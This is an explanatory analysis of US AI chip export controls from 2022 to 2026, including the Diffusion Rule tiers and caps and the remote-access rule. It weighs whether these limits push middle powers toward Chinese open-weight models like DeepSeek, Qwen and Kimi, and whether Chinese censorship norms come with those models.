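# Whether limits on chip exports push middle powers toward Chinese open-weight AI models and their norms

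## United States chip limits and downloadable AI models

The United States restricts exports of the advanced computer chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Its first such controls, in October 2022, targeted China. In January 2025 the government announced ceilings on how many of these chips most countries could import, including several US allies. It dropped the ceilings before they limited anyone's purchases, considered other schemes, and in November 2026 adopted a narrower rule that requires government approval for many sales to five more countries.

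Critics of United States limits on chip exports argue that a country that cannot buy enough American hardware will turn to Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, which anyone can download, and that these models will bring Chinese censorship and safety practices with them. The critics are mostly concerned with middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China that have AI ambitions and some bargaining power. Writers on the subject differ on which countries count as middle powers.

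The criticism raises the separate questions of whether chip limits cause countries to adopt Chinese models and what the adopters inherit from the models' makers. A government that faces no chip limits could choose a Chinese model because it is cheap, and still end up with its censorship. Or a real shortage of chips could push a ministry to adopt a Chinese model, whose political slant its engineers then train away.

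### Models, weights and three ways to use them

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that set how heavily the result of each operation counts. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is close to meaningless. During training, the model processes large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the output improves. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of chips and several months or more, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the regulation at the centre of the dispute. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. One answer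 takes little computing power, but a service with millions of users takes a great deal, so a chip shortage can hurt a country that never trains its own models.

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private and runs it only on servers the developer chooses. Customers reach it through an app or a paid programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, though the licence may set conditions. Open-weight models appeal to countries with few chips because someone else has already paid for the training. Users can also fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on new data, such as texts in the national language, at a small fraction of the original cost. The result is called a derivative model. In distillation, a developer instead trains one model on the outputs of another and doesn't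 need the original weights.

There are three ways to use a Chinese open-weight model. The simplest is through the developer's own app or API. The model runs on servers the developer controls, and the developer can filter requests and answers in addition to whatever behavior was trained into the weights. The user needs no advanced chips. The second way is through a hosted service, in which another company, perhaps an American cloud provider, sells access to the same weights on its own machines. That company supplies the chips and decides which filters to add. Finally, the user can download the weights and run them on hardware they own or rent. They can then fine-tune the model freely, with no outside filter and without sharing data with another company, but the largest models require the processors that US rules control.

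A chip shortage may make it harder for a country to train its own AI model and so push it towards another country's. But the shortage alone does not explain why it would choose a Chinese model over an American one. A country without chips can reach American models over the internet as easily as Chinese ones, and a country with a few chips can run open-weight models from either side. A preference for Chinese models would need a further reason, such as price, quality or distrust of Washington.

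A model asked about a banned political subject may refuse, which means openly declining to answer, or deflect, which means answering around the subject, for instance with an official line. Safeguards are the trained behaviour and filters meant to stop a model from helping with crime, attacks or other serious harm. Alignment norms are broader shared expectations about what a model should refuse, how it should treat contested subjects, and how developers should test it before release. Downloaded weights can carry refusals and safeguards, but not norms about testing, which are habits of people and institutions. BIS also noted that anyone with access to the weights can remove safeguards more easily. The same access gives an adopter a chance to undo censorship.

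### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

BIS published the regulation, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. Earlier controls covered countries where BIS considered even a small number of advanced chips dangerous, while this rule covered large numbers of chips in countries that were not themselves the concern. Chinese companies had reportedly used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and BIS wanted to know about such sales wherever they took place. It also wanted the largest computing clusters, which can train the most advanced models, to be in places with a low risk of theft or diversion. However, *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that cheap power, easy construction and financial incentives draw investment to jurisdictions that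 may not share American priorities and that the United States cannot easily insulate from China.

The United States can regulate chips that factories in Taiwan make for customers in Warsaw because its export law applies to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. The Diffusion Rule extended the law's coverage of advanced AI chips to every destination and sorted the destinations into three groups, which commentators came to call tiers.

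Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose the 18 because their governments had measures against diversion and their firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the existing near-ban on sales to them remained unchanged.

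Tier 2 covered every other country. It included India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as one might expect, but also Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and several NATO members: Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. Only ten of the European Union's 27 member states were in the top group.

The rule capped the total computing power of the advanced chips that each Tier 2 country could import. BIS measured computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. Each country's cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, which equals just under 50,000 H100s, or half as many of a newer chip with twice the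 TPP.

The cap was one of several ceilings, and not the highest.

| Allowance in Tier 2 | TPP | H100-equivalents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap, with government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Approved company, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
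| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

A university or mid-sized firm that wanted a thousand H100s would not have needed a licence. It would have certified to the seller that the order kept it within the yearly limit, and the seller would have had to send the certificate to BIS and report the shipment. Larger orders would have needed a licence. BIS would have presumed approval until licensed sales to the country reached the cap, then refused further licences. A government that gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips could have had its country's cap as much as doubled.

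The largest allowances were for companies that passed a security review by several US agencies. A data-centre operator from a Tier 2 country could apply to become a "national validated end user", and its chips would not have counted against the country cap. Several such companies could have operated in one country, each with its own allowance. Cloud companies from Tier 1 could apply for a universal version that let them build almost anywhere outside Tier 3. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7 per cent in any single country there, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

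The cap of 50,000 chips per country applied only to buyers who had not gone through American vetting, so a country could hold more than that in total. This made the limit much looser, but it helped governments less if they wanted computing power to avoid depending on another state's approval, because every way to exceed the cap required approval from the US government.

BIS sized the allowances for approved companies in Tier 2 so that their clusters would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it thought the most advanced models would require. It wrote that users could still develop "any AI models short of the frontier" within the country cap.

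The rule also covered model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and BIS would presume denial outside Tier 1. A Tier 2 company was therefore unlikely to be able to hold the weights of a leading American closed model on its own servers, although Tier 1 companies could store such weights in Tier 2 data centres under security conditions. The rule exempted open-weight models. BIS reasoned that small firms and independent researchers gained a lot from them, that the best of them were weaker than the best closed models, and that none was known to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal a model when they could download a better one. The rule placed no new restrictions on apps and APIs.

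The caps would have limited the chips located in a country, but people there could still have used ChatGPT and its rivals over the internet and downloaded any open-weight model, American or Chinese. Five days after the rule appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, and the exemption for open weights began to look more important than it had when BIS drafted it.

### From caps to licences, 2023 to 2026

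Much of the public argument confuses caps with licence requirements. A cap limits the quantity that can be sold. A licence requirement sets no such limit but makes a sale subject to government approval. The government may approve every application, but it can also delay or block a purchase, and the buyer cannot be sure of the outcome in advance. The Diffusion Rule used licences to administer caps, while the measures that have actually constrained buyers in middle powers used licences alone.

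The first of these, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023, more than a year before the Diffusion Rule. It extended chip licensing beyond China to several groups of countries that the bureau considered risky for other reasons, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states, Kazakhstan and its Central Asian neighbours, and Vietnam. Buyers there have needed permission for advanced chips ever since. If scarcity of American chips pushes countries towards Chinese models, these countries have been under that pressure the longest.

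The caps were part of the Diffusion Rule, which formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with its main provisions until 15 May. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the requirements and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and American partners and allies had protested against the rule, according to the firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

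The country caps never took effect in practice. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, but BIS never refused a sale because a country had used up its allowance. There is therefore no known case of a country hitting its cap and then switching to a Chinese model. If the caps influenced anyone, it was during the four months when governments had reason to expect them, or through the longer uncertainty about what would replace them. Morrison Foerster says it remained unclear after May 2025 which parts of the rule were still valid.

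Meanwhile, on 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the order behind the American AI Exports Program, which promotes the sale of American AI abroad as a package of hardware, models and applications. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) set the goal that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". Officials evidently hope that countries adopting American technology will adopt American norms too, and critics of the chip limits fear the same effect from Chinese technology. The programme moved slowly. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited public comments until 28 November, and the call for proposals (Federal Register, 2026) ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The Commerce Department aimed to decide on each proposal within 60 days of finding it complete, so on that schedule the last decisions were due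 around mid-September 2026.

The United States has loosened some chip limits and considered stricter ones. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required permits for chip exports worldwide, even to the old Tier 1 countries.

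BIS's promised replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country caps and the controls on closed model weights. BIS wrote that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced." According to Morrison Foerster, the surviving parts include an exception for companies that manufacture or develop chips, and the worldwide reach over chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

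Most of the new text concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that cloud computing was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not import a chip could therefore legally use the same chip in a data centre in a third country. Now a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give companies based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

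In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) described it as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, and repeated that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology. Apart from any effect on demand in middle powers, the rule may affect the supply of Chinese models, because one of its stated purposes is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced ones. If it succeeds, there could be fewer strong Chinese models to download, or they could be released later.

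For middle powers, the more direct change is a licence requirement for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. All five had been in Tier 2, and the 2023 licensing had not covered them. The rule sets no national ceiling on their imports. It also exempts chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company that wants the same chips has to apply for one. The rule burdens domestic ownership of computing power rather than access to American services, and it most affects governments that want to run AI on their own machines.

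The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also warned governments that tolerate evasion of the rule to expect consequences, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the US export control system.

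## The case that chip limits push countries toward Chinese AI

By December 2024, while the AI Diffusion Rule was still a draft, American technology companies with a financial stake in selling chips or cloud computing were arguing that it would drive other countries to Chinese AI. Trump administration officials used the same argument in 2025 to explain why they were dropping the rule. Researchers at several institutes, who had no products to sell, accepted parts of the argument.

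Its holders rarely set it out step by step. In full, it needs four premises:

1. Chip limits leave a country with fewer American chips than it wants, or unsure whether it can buy more later.
2. China can supply a substitute, whether chips, cloud services or models.
3. A country that adopts one Chinese product tends to adopt the others.
4. The makers' values and safety habits come with the technology.

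A company worried about lost sales can make its case using only the premises up to and including the one that China has a substitute to offer. Anyone worried about censorship and safety practices needs all four premises and must also show that countries would adopt Chinese AI models, since a country could buy Chinese servers and run American software on them.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument is Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, which its president, Brad Smith, published in February 2025. Smith argued that the caps made customers in Tier 2 countries doubt that they could buy enough computing power in future, so they would look elsewhere and the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion that year on AI infrastructure, more than half of it in the United States,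 and had data centres in many of the capped countries. It did want to keep the rule's security standards for data centres, which a company of its size can probably meet more easily than a small competitor.

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the software and cloud company Oracle, wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that the rule "likely pushes the rest of the world to Chinese technology" and would shrink the global market for American chip firms by 80 per cent. Nvidia had over 80 per cent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2025 Nvidia complained that the rule would weaken American competitiveness, but it did not claim that other countries would turn to China.

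The companies making this argument have a commercial motive, though it may still be true, and they talk to the customers it concerns. But Microsoft reported its customers' worries without naming a customer that had switched to a Chinese supplier or planned to.

The most prominent advocate of this view within the government was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. In May 2025, as Trump began a tour of the Gulf, Sacks told an investment forum in Riyadh that the rule had restricted the spread of American technology worldwide, as Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported for Reuters. Sacks has also argued that withholding chips would drive the Gulf states "into the arms of China" and help to create a "Huawei Belt and Road". The phrase combines the names of China's largest telecoms company and the country's overseas infrastructure programme. The political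 scientist Andrew Leber quotes and disputes these remarks in *Can Trump’s AI diplomacy succeed, or is it doomed to fail?* (2025), arguing that no quantity of American chips would persuade the Gulf states to break with China.

The argument became official policy in July 2025, when the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* warned that leaving foreign demand unmet would be "an unforced error", because the countries concerned would go to America's rivals instead. It also proposed stricter enforcement of chip controls, and tariffs against partners that sell China what the United States withholds. The administration evidently thinks that the argument applies to friendly buyers and that it does not rule out controls.

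### Shortage and the fear of shortage

The simplest version of the case is that a cap leaves a country short of chips. To estimate the shortage, Glueck (2025), in *America Last?*, divided the 25 per cent of its computing power that an approved American cloud company could place in Tier 2 by the 7 per cent limit for any one country. Such a company could use up its whole allowance in three and a half countries, and Glueck concluded that most of the others would get nothing from these companies. But three and a half is the minimum number of countries needed to use up the allowance. A company could also have spread its chips thinly over fifty countries, and each country would still have had its own cap to draw on. Hmaidi and Chang, in *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress*, a February 2025 commentary for the German research institute MERICS, judged the national quotas high enough to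 make little difference in the short run.

The caps never took effect, so the more serious version of the argument is about whether buyers can count on future supply. A data centre takes years to plan and build, and its owner cares about chip supply throughout. This is why Microsoft wrote more about customers' confidence than about a current shortage. Smith also warned that Beijing was telling governments they "can't rely on the US", according to Semafor (2025).

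Keeping a Chinese alternative ready is like buying insurance. A government can estimate the chance of losing American supply and multiply it by the damage that loss would do if no alternative were ready. If the result is greater than the cost of keeping the alternative ready, doing so is worthwhile. A cap that no country has reached can still raise the government's estimate of that chance, and so can a licence requirement under which Washington has approved every application so far.

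For models, c is very low, because anyone can download Qwen and keep a few engineers familiar with it. But a downloaded model protects only against losing access to other models, and it still needs chips to run. A downloaded American open-weight model would give the same protection, because its developer cannot take back the copy. A government that feared for its chip supply would do better to hedge with Chinese chips or a contract with a Chinese cloud company. The insurance argument therefore explains interest in Chinese hardware better than interest in Chinese models.

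Countries may act out of resentment as well as calculation. Harithas compared the tiers to classes on a train, with Tier 2 countries "stuck in coach". Oracle's Glueck noted that Poland and Switzerland were on the favoured list in a draft but not in the final rule, and Smith wrote that Polish leaders were asking why. Hmaidi and Chang reported bad feeling in many European capitals, although they expected little practical effect. The National (2025) reported that Sacks, speaking about the Gulf in July 2025, asked, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in a CNAS (2025) commentary that the United States would need sustained diplomacy to rebuild its reputation as a reliable technology partner. If Egan is right, repealing the rule did not by itself undo the harm.

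This version is hard to refute. If distrust can push countries towards Chinese AI even when the limits don't bind, and after they are repealed, it could explain any purchase of Chinese AI in any year. The best direct evidence would be a government document, written before the purchase, that cites American controls as the reason for it. Comparing Portugal, which was in Tier 2, with Spain, which was in Tier 1, would also help. American tariffs could cause the same distrust, but both countries are in the European Union and face much the same tariffs, so these are unlikely to explain a difference between them. The ranking would be a plausible cause if Portuguese agencies moved towards Chinese AI after January 2025 and Spanish ones did not, but not if both moved at the same pace.

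The Gulf offers a test from the other direction because Washington loosened its limits there. Critics had said that the Diffusion Rule would encourage Tier 2 countries to adopt Chinese AI infrastructure, and the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, observed that repealing the rule would test this in real time. By November 2025 the Commerce Department had approved the export of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to state-owned companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Leber expects both states to keep building computing capacity with China whatever the United States does, partly because they doubt that the American lead will last. That would suggest that their reasons for hedging don't depend on chip limits.

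### China as the alternative supplier

A country that cannot buy American chips, or fears that it soon won't be able to, needs another supplier. Glueck argues that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because AI work can be divided among many chips. He calls this rule of thumb Mario's Law. In his account, Chinese firms would sell weaker chips cheaply with help from the state. Orders from countries that Washington had shut out would then pay for further development, so Beijing could spend less on subsidies.

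DeepSeek released its R1 model days after the Diffusion Rule came out. Glueck thought the model strengthened this argument, because early reports indicated that DeepSeek had trained a current model on older hardware. He argued that customers without American technology would turn to "an AI stack based around models like DeepSeek", which Chinese cloud companies would run for them. This closes the gap in the insurance argument, because the customer needs no chips of its own and gets the Chinese model and computing power together.

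Glueck also conceded that China's alternatives "may be inferior for now". Two months earlier, in the post predicting that China would take most of the world's advanced AI business, Glueck had called the American lead in cloud computing "currently insurmountable". Harithas criticised the rule for its harm to allies but thought that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term because it was at least one to two generations behind. Hmaidi and Chang argued that the limits cause anger but do not make anyone switch. They pointed out that DeepSeek itself relied on Nvidia chips, and said other governments would have no choice but to accept American rules until China or another country could supply high-end chips to the world.

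Contracts would largely show whether Glueck is right. His claim would gain support if a national cloud project applied for American chips, waited for a licence and then signed with Huawei or Alibaba. If projects in the same position kept waiting, shrank their plans or rented from an American company, that would indicate that there was no adequate Chinese substitute at the time. A Chinese model running on licensed Nvidia chips would not count for or against the claim, because the buyer got the chips and chose the model separately.

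### The telecoms precedent

Critics of the limits often compare AI with mobile networks. Glueck (2024) argues in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that Huawei won a dominant share of the world telecoms market with cheap, subsidised equipment that covered the whole network. He writes that the United States in effect "handed the entire continent's telco business to Huawei" in Africa, and predicts that countries outside Washington's favoured group would now form their own club under Chinese leadership. Microsoft made the same comparison with China's rapid rise in 5G. Some critics cite drones instead. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that Chinese drones arguably spread across the world after the United States limited its own drone exports. The drone case is closer to that of chips in one respect, since it began with an export limit.

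The comparison implies that buying one Chinese product leads to buying others. A network operator that has bought a supplier's masts and switches will find it costly to change suppliers, so it has reason to buy the next generation from the same firm. If AI works similarly, a ministry that starts with a free Chinese model might later rent Chinese servers to run it, train its staff on Chinese tools and eventually buy Chinese chips. The Trump administration relies on the same logic when it promotes American hardware, models and standards as a single package. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Sacks said the administration's aim in the Gulf sales was to "cement American technology as the global standard" before competitors could catch up.

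The Gulf states have so far mixed their suppliers. They use Chinese mobile networks and solar panels, and their imports from China have nearly tripled since 2010, yet they are also among the most eager buyers of Nvidia chips. Saudi entities work with SenseTime, a Hong Kong-based AI company under American sanctions, and Saudi Arabia has a data-centre partnership with Elon Musk's xAI. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to cut its ties with Huawei as a condition of a partnership with Microsoft. But Leber writes that G42 sold its Chinese holdings to another state-run firm under the same member of the royal family. Owning Chinese infrastructure did not stop these governments from buying American AI, but it may have made them unwilling to give up Chinese suppliers altogether.

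If the premise is right, organisations that adopt DeepSeek or Qwen should later buy more Chinese cloud services and chips than similar organisations that do not. A ministry that runs Qwen for years on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre would be a counterexample, because it would have adopted only the model.

### Values in the technology

The advocates say least about how Chinese values would spread. Microsoft and Nvidia did not mention censorship or safety practices in their statements against the rule. Glueck warned that if the United States lost, AI would become "solely a tool to strengthen authoritarianism, repression, and surveillance", but did not explain how an African bank or a Polish hospital would come to use it that way.

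In the Action Plan, the administration wanted leading open models "founded on American values" and thought open-weight models could become global standards in parts of business and research. It also directed a Commerce Department office to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The assumption is that a widely used model shapes what its users read and what developers treat as normal.

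The premise that Chinese models spread Chinese norms combines two effects that need different evidence. The first is the model's own behaviour, such as refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Tests could show whether this behaviour survives in the versions that adopters deploy, in their own languages. The second is a change in the adopter's institutions, such as a regulator copying Chinese rules on what a model may say. Only a change that followed adoption would count, since a government that already censored its press might choose a Chinese model because it suited existing policy. If engineers routinely trained the refusals away and regulators kept their existing rules, the premise would fail even in a country that used Chinese models everywhere.

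### Southeast Asian reactions to the November 2026 rule

BIS announced its new licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries on 16 November 2026. Officials in Southeast Asia were mostly cooperative in their first responses. Singapore's government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it was discussing the details with American authorities and affected companies (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, said the country did not want to become a transit point for American chips bound for China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. All three governments had reason to show they took smuggling seriously. Days earlier, reports had linked Nvidia's chief executive to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based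 cloud company that allegedly passed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Malaysia has more to lose than most countries because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply with the US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The ministry would ask Washington to clarify the licensing terms and then inform all 117 approved projects. Johari added that Malaysia had not yet received evidence that tenants of its data centres had illegally re-exported chips.

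Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating about China. In an interview covered in The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026), he said the curbs would not change Malaysia's ties with Beijing. He said Malaysia was not leaning towards either power, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that US companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He said it would reject any condition that kept Chinese companies from investing and producing for their own markets. Anwar said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

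That remark fits Hmaidi and Chang's expectation that countries will resent American rules but follow them anyway. The defence of Chinese investment looks more like hedging, but Anwar presented it as continuing existing policy, and it concerned factories rather than AI models. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that by 6 December Anwar found the matter quite worrying, though under control for now, and had told two ministers to assess the damage.

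Public statements from the first three weeks are weak evidence, because a government whose companies need American licences has good reason to sound cooperative. The decisions of Malaysian data-centre operators, who now need licences that their American competitors do not, will be more informative.

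## The case that price and control matter more than chips

Chinese models may be spreading because they are cheap, capable and easy to modify, which would appeal to developers even if they had unlimited chips. If so, critics of the chip limits are wrong to blame the limits for the spread. Separately, the critics could be wrong that adopters inherit Chinese norms, since anyone who downloads a model can change how it behaves.

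### What developers choose

In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Munga (2026) argues that Washington is so intent on building the most advanced model that it neglects the competition over whose models people use. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models and decide how far customers can adapt them, while Chinese companies more often publish their models' weights. Munga writes that African developers are "choosing what China offers" rather than choosing China, and that a competitive American product could win them back.

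Munga's example is Sunflower, a Ugandan language model whose developer built it on Qwen but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about as much to train, needed less computing power to run and could fit on phones. Scarce computing power did influence the developer's choice, but in favour of the American model. This single case can't establish how developers across Africa choose models, but it does show that switching is possible.

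### Prices, licences and the capability gap

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. The tokens a model writes cost more than those it reads.

| Model | Developer | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | $20 |
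| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI (US) | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | $10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | $3.96 at peak hours, $1.98 otherwise |

These list prices date from August to November 2026. The Astra price comes from *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026), the Fable price from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), and the DeepSeek prices from Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) gives the other three in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* and reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 on its general index in October, ahead of Astra at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. Kimi therefore scored slightly higher than Astra at a fifth of the price, but it was no cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol.

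The price gap used to be wider. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that in January 2026 Kimi K2.5 had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and cost a quarter as much. DeepSeek has since raised its peak price for V4-Pro more than fourfold, while Anthropic cut the price of its top models by 20 per cent in November. Prices per token can mislead, because some models use many more tokens than others for the same job. Kimi K3.1 Pro is slow and wordy, but it was still cheaper per task than Opus 5.5, according to Song (2026) in the South Korean outlet Wikitree. Song put Kimi's cost at $2.11 per task and found that Opus cost 2.8 times as much.

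Someone who downloads the weights pays no fee per token but must supply the chips, electricity and engineers. The files for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes, so holding one copy in memory takes about twenty H100s. Smaller open-weight models run on far less hardware.

Licences determine how much a user can do without the developer's permission. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model limited large-scale commercial use in 2024, and Alibaba restricted some versions of Qwen 2.5. A year later, both companies were using standard licences that allow almost any use, modification or redistribution (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Moonshot AI's licence for *Kimi-K3* is stricter. It lets anyone run, modify and sell the model, but a company that sells access to it as a service needs a separate agreement once its and its affiliates' combined revenue exceeds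 $20 million over twelve months.

That threshold is so low that almost every cloud provider will need a contract with Moonshot, according to Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China. A ministry can still use K3 internally without a contract, but a large national cloud company would probably need one to sell access to local firms. Interconnected adds that such contracts would make it easier for the US government to stop American providers from offering the model, for instance by sanctioning Moonshot.

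Quality is the other part of the comparison. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a fixed scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best open model's lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

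Other measurements show open models further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably the better guide.

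A lag of several months may not matter for translating forms or answering customers. Meinhardt and colleagues write that users took up DeepSeek's early models because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough. There was also little competition from American open models. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese companies outranked the best American open-weight model on a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, which allows a test of Munga's prediction. If it is right, some developers should now move to Ergo, unless its remaining three-month lag or the cost of running it puts them off.

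Critics of the limits can answer that price and chips are hard to separate. If a licence requirement makes chips scarce in a country, renting them there costs more, and a model that needs fewer of them becomes more attractive. But this effect should favour efficient models from any country, as it did in Uganda.

They can also point out that a government planning a data centre thinks further ahead than a developer choosing a model for an app. Such a government may want chips and models that work together. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei has announced that its AI hardware supports the model, so a buyer who distrusts Washington could get both from China. Munga's argument about developers does not rule out such a purchase.

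### Why Chinese companies release their weights

If Chinese companies published their weights only because of American policy, they might stop if that policy changed. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Takshashila Institution in India, proposes five explanations for the releases, several of which may be true at once.

The first explanation is that the models cost less to make than they appear to. Chinese developers save money by distilling American models and by using designs that activate only part of the model for each request. Kotasthane and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1, but that covers only the last stage of training, which started from a base model DeepSeek already had. They also cite an estimate of about $200 million for a leading open-weight model in 2026, which is not cheap. A related explanation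 is that China can afford the expense because state-dominated banks channel household savings into favoured industries and provincial governments subsidise computing.

Prestige is another motive. A strong free model gives foreign governments an alternative to American suppliers, and Beijing came to see this as useful after DeepSeek's success, though the authors found no evidence that the state was behind that success. Companies also have a commercial reason to hurt competitors, since OpenAI and Anthropic cannot charge as much when a rival gives away something nearly as good. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in March 2024 that it would probably be irrational for a company to open a leading model, and that laggards might open theirs instead. Moonshot later opened its own models.

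The fifth explanation is that free models help companies sell other things. Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for the computing power needed to run them. Critics of chip limits fear this same sequence, in which customers start with a free model and end up paying for Chinese servers. Kotasthane and colleagues do not think it has gone very far abroad. They judge that foreign customers are not yet locked in, because those customers can still afford to rewrite their software and retrain their models if they leave.

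They reject the theory that Chinese companies open their models because US controls leave them too few chips to serve users themselves. Alibaba has the most computing power in China and also publishes the most open-weight models, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This is good evidence against chip scarcity as the general cause, but scarcity may still matter for particular companies. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when it launched K3, and in Interconnected's view, it almost certainly needs other providers to meet demand. Luong calls it an open question whether China's approach reflects preference or necessity.

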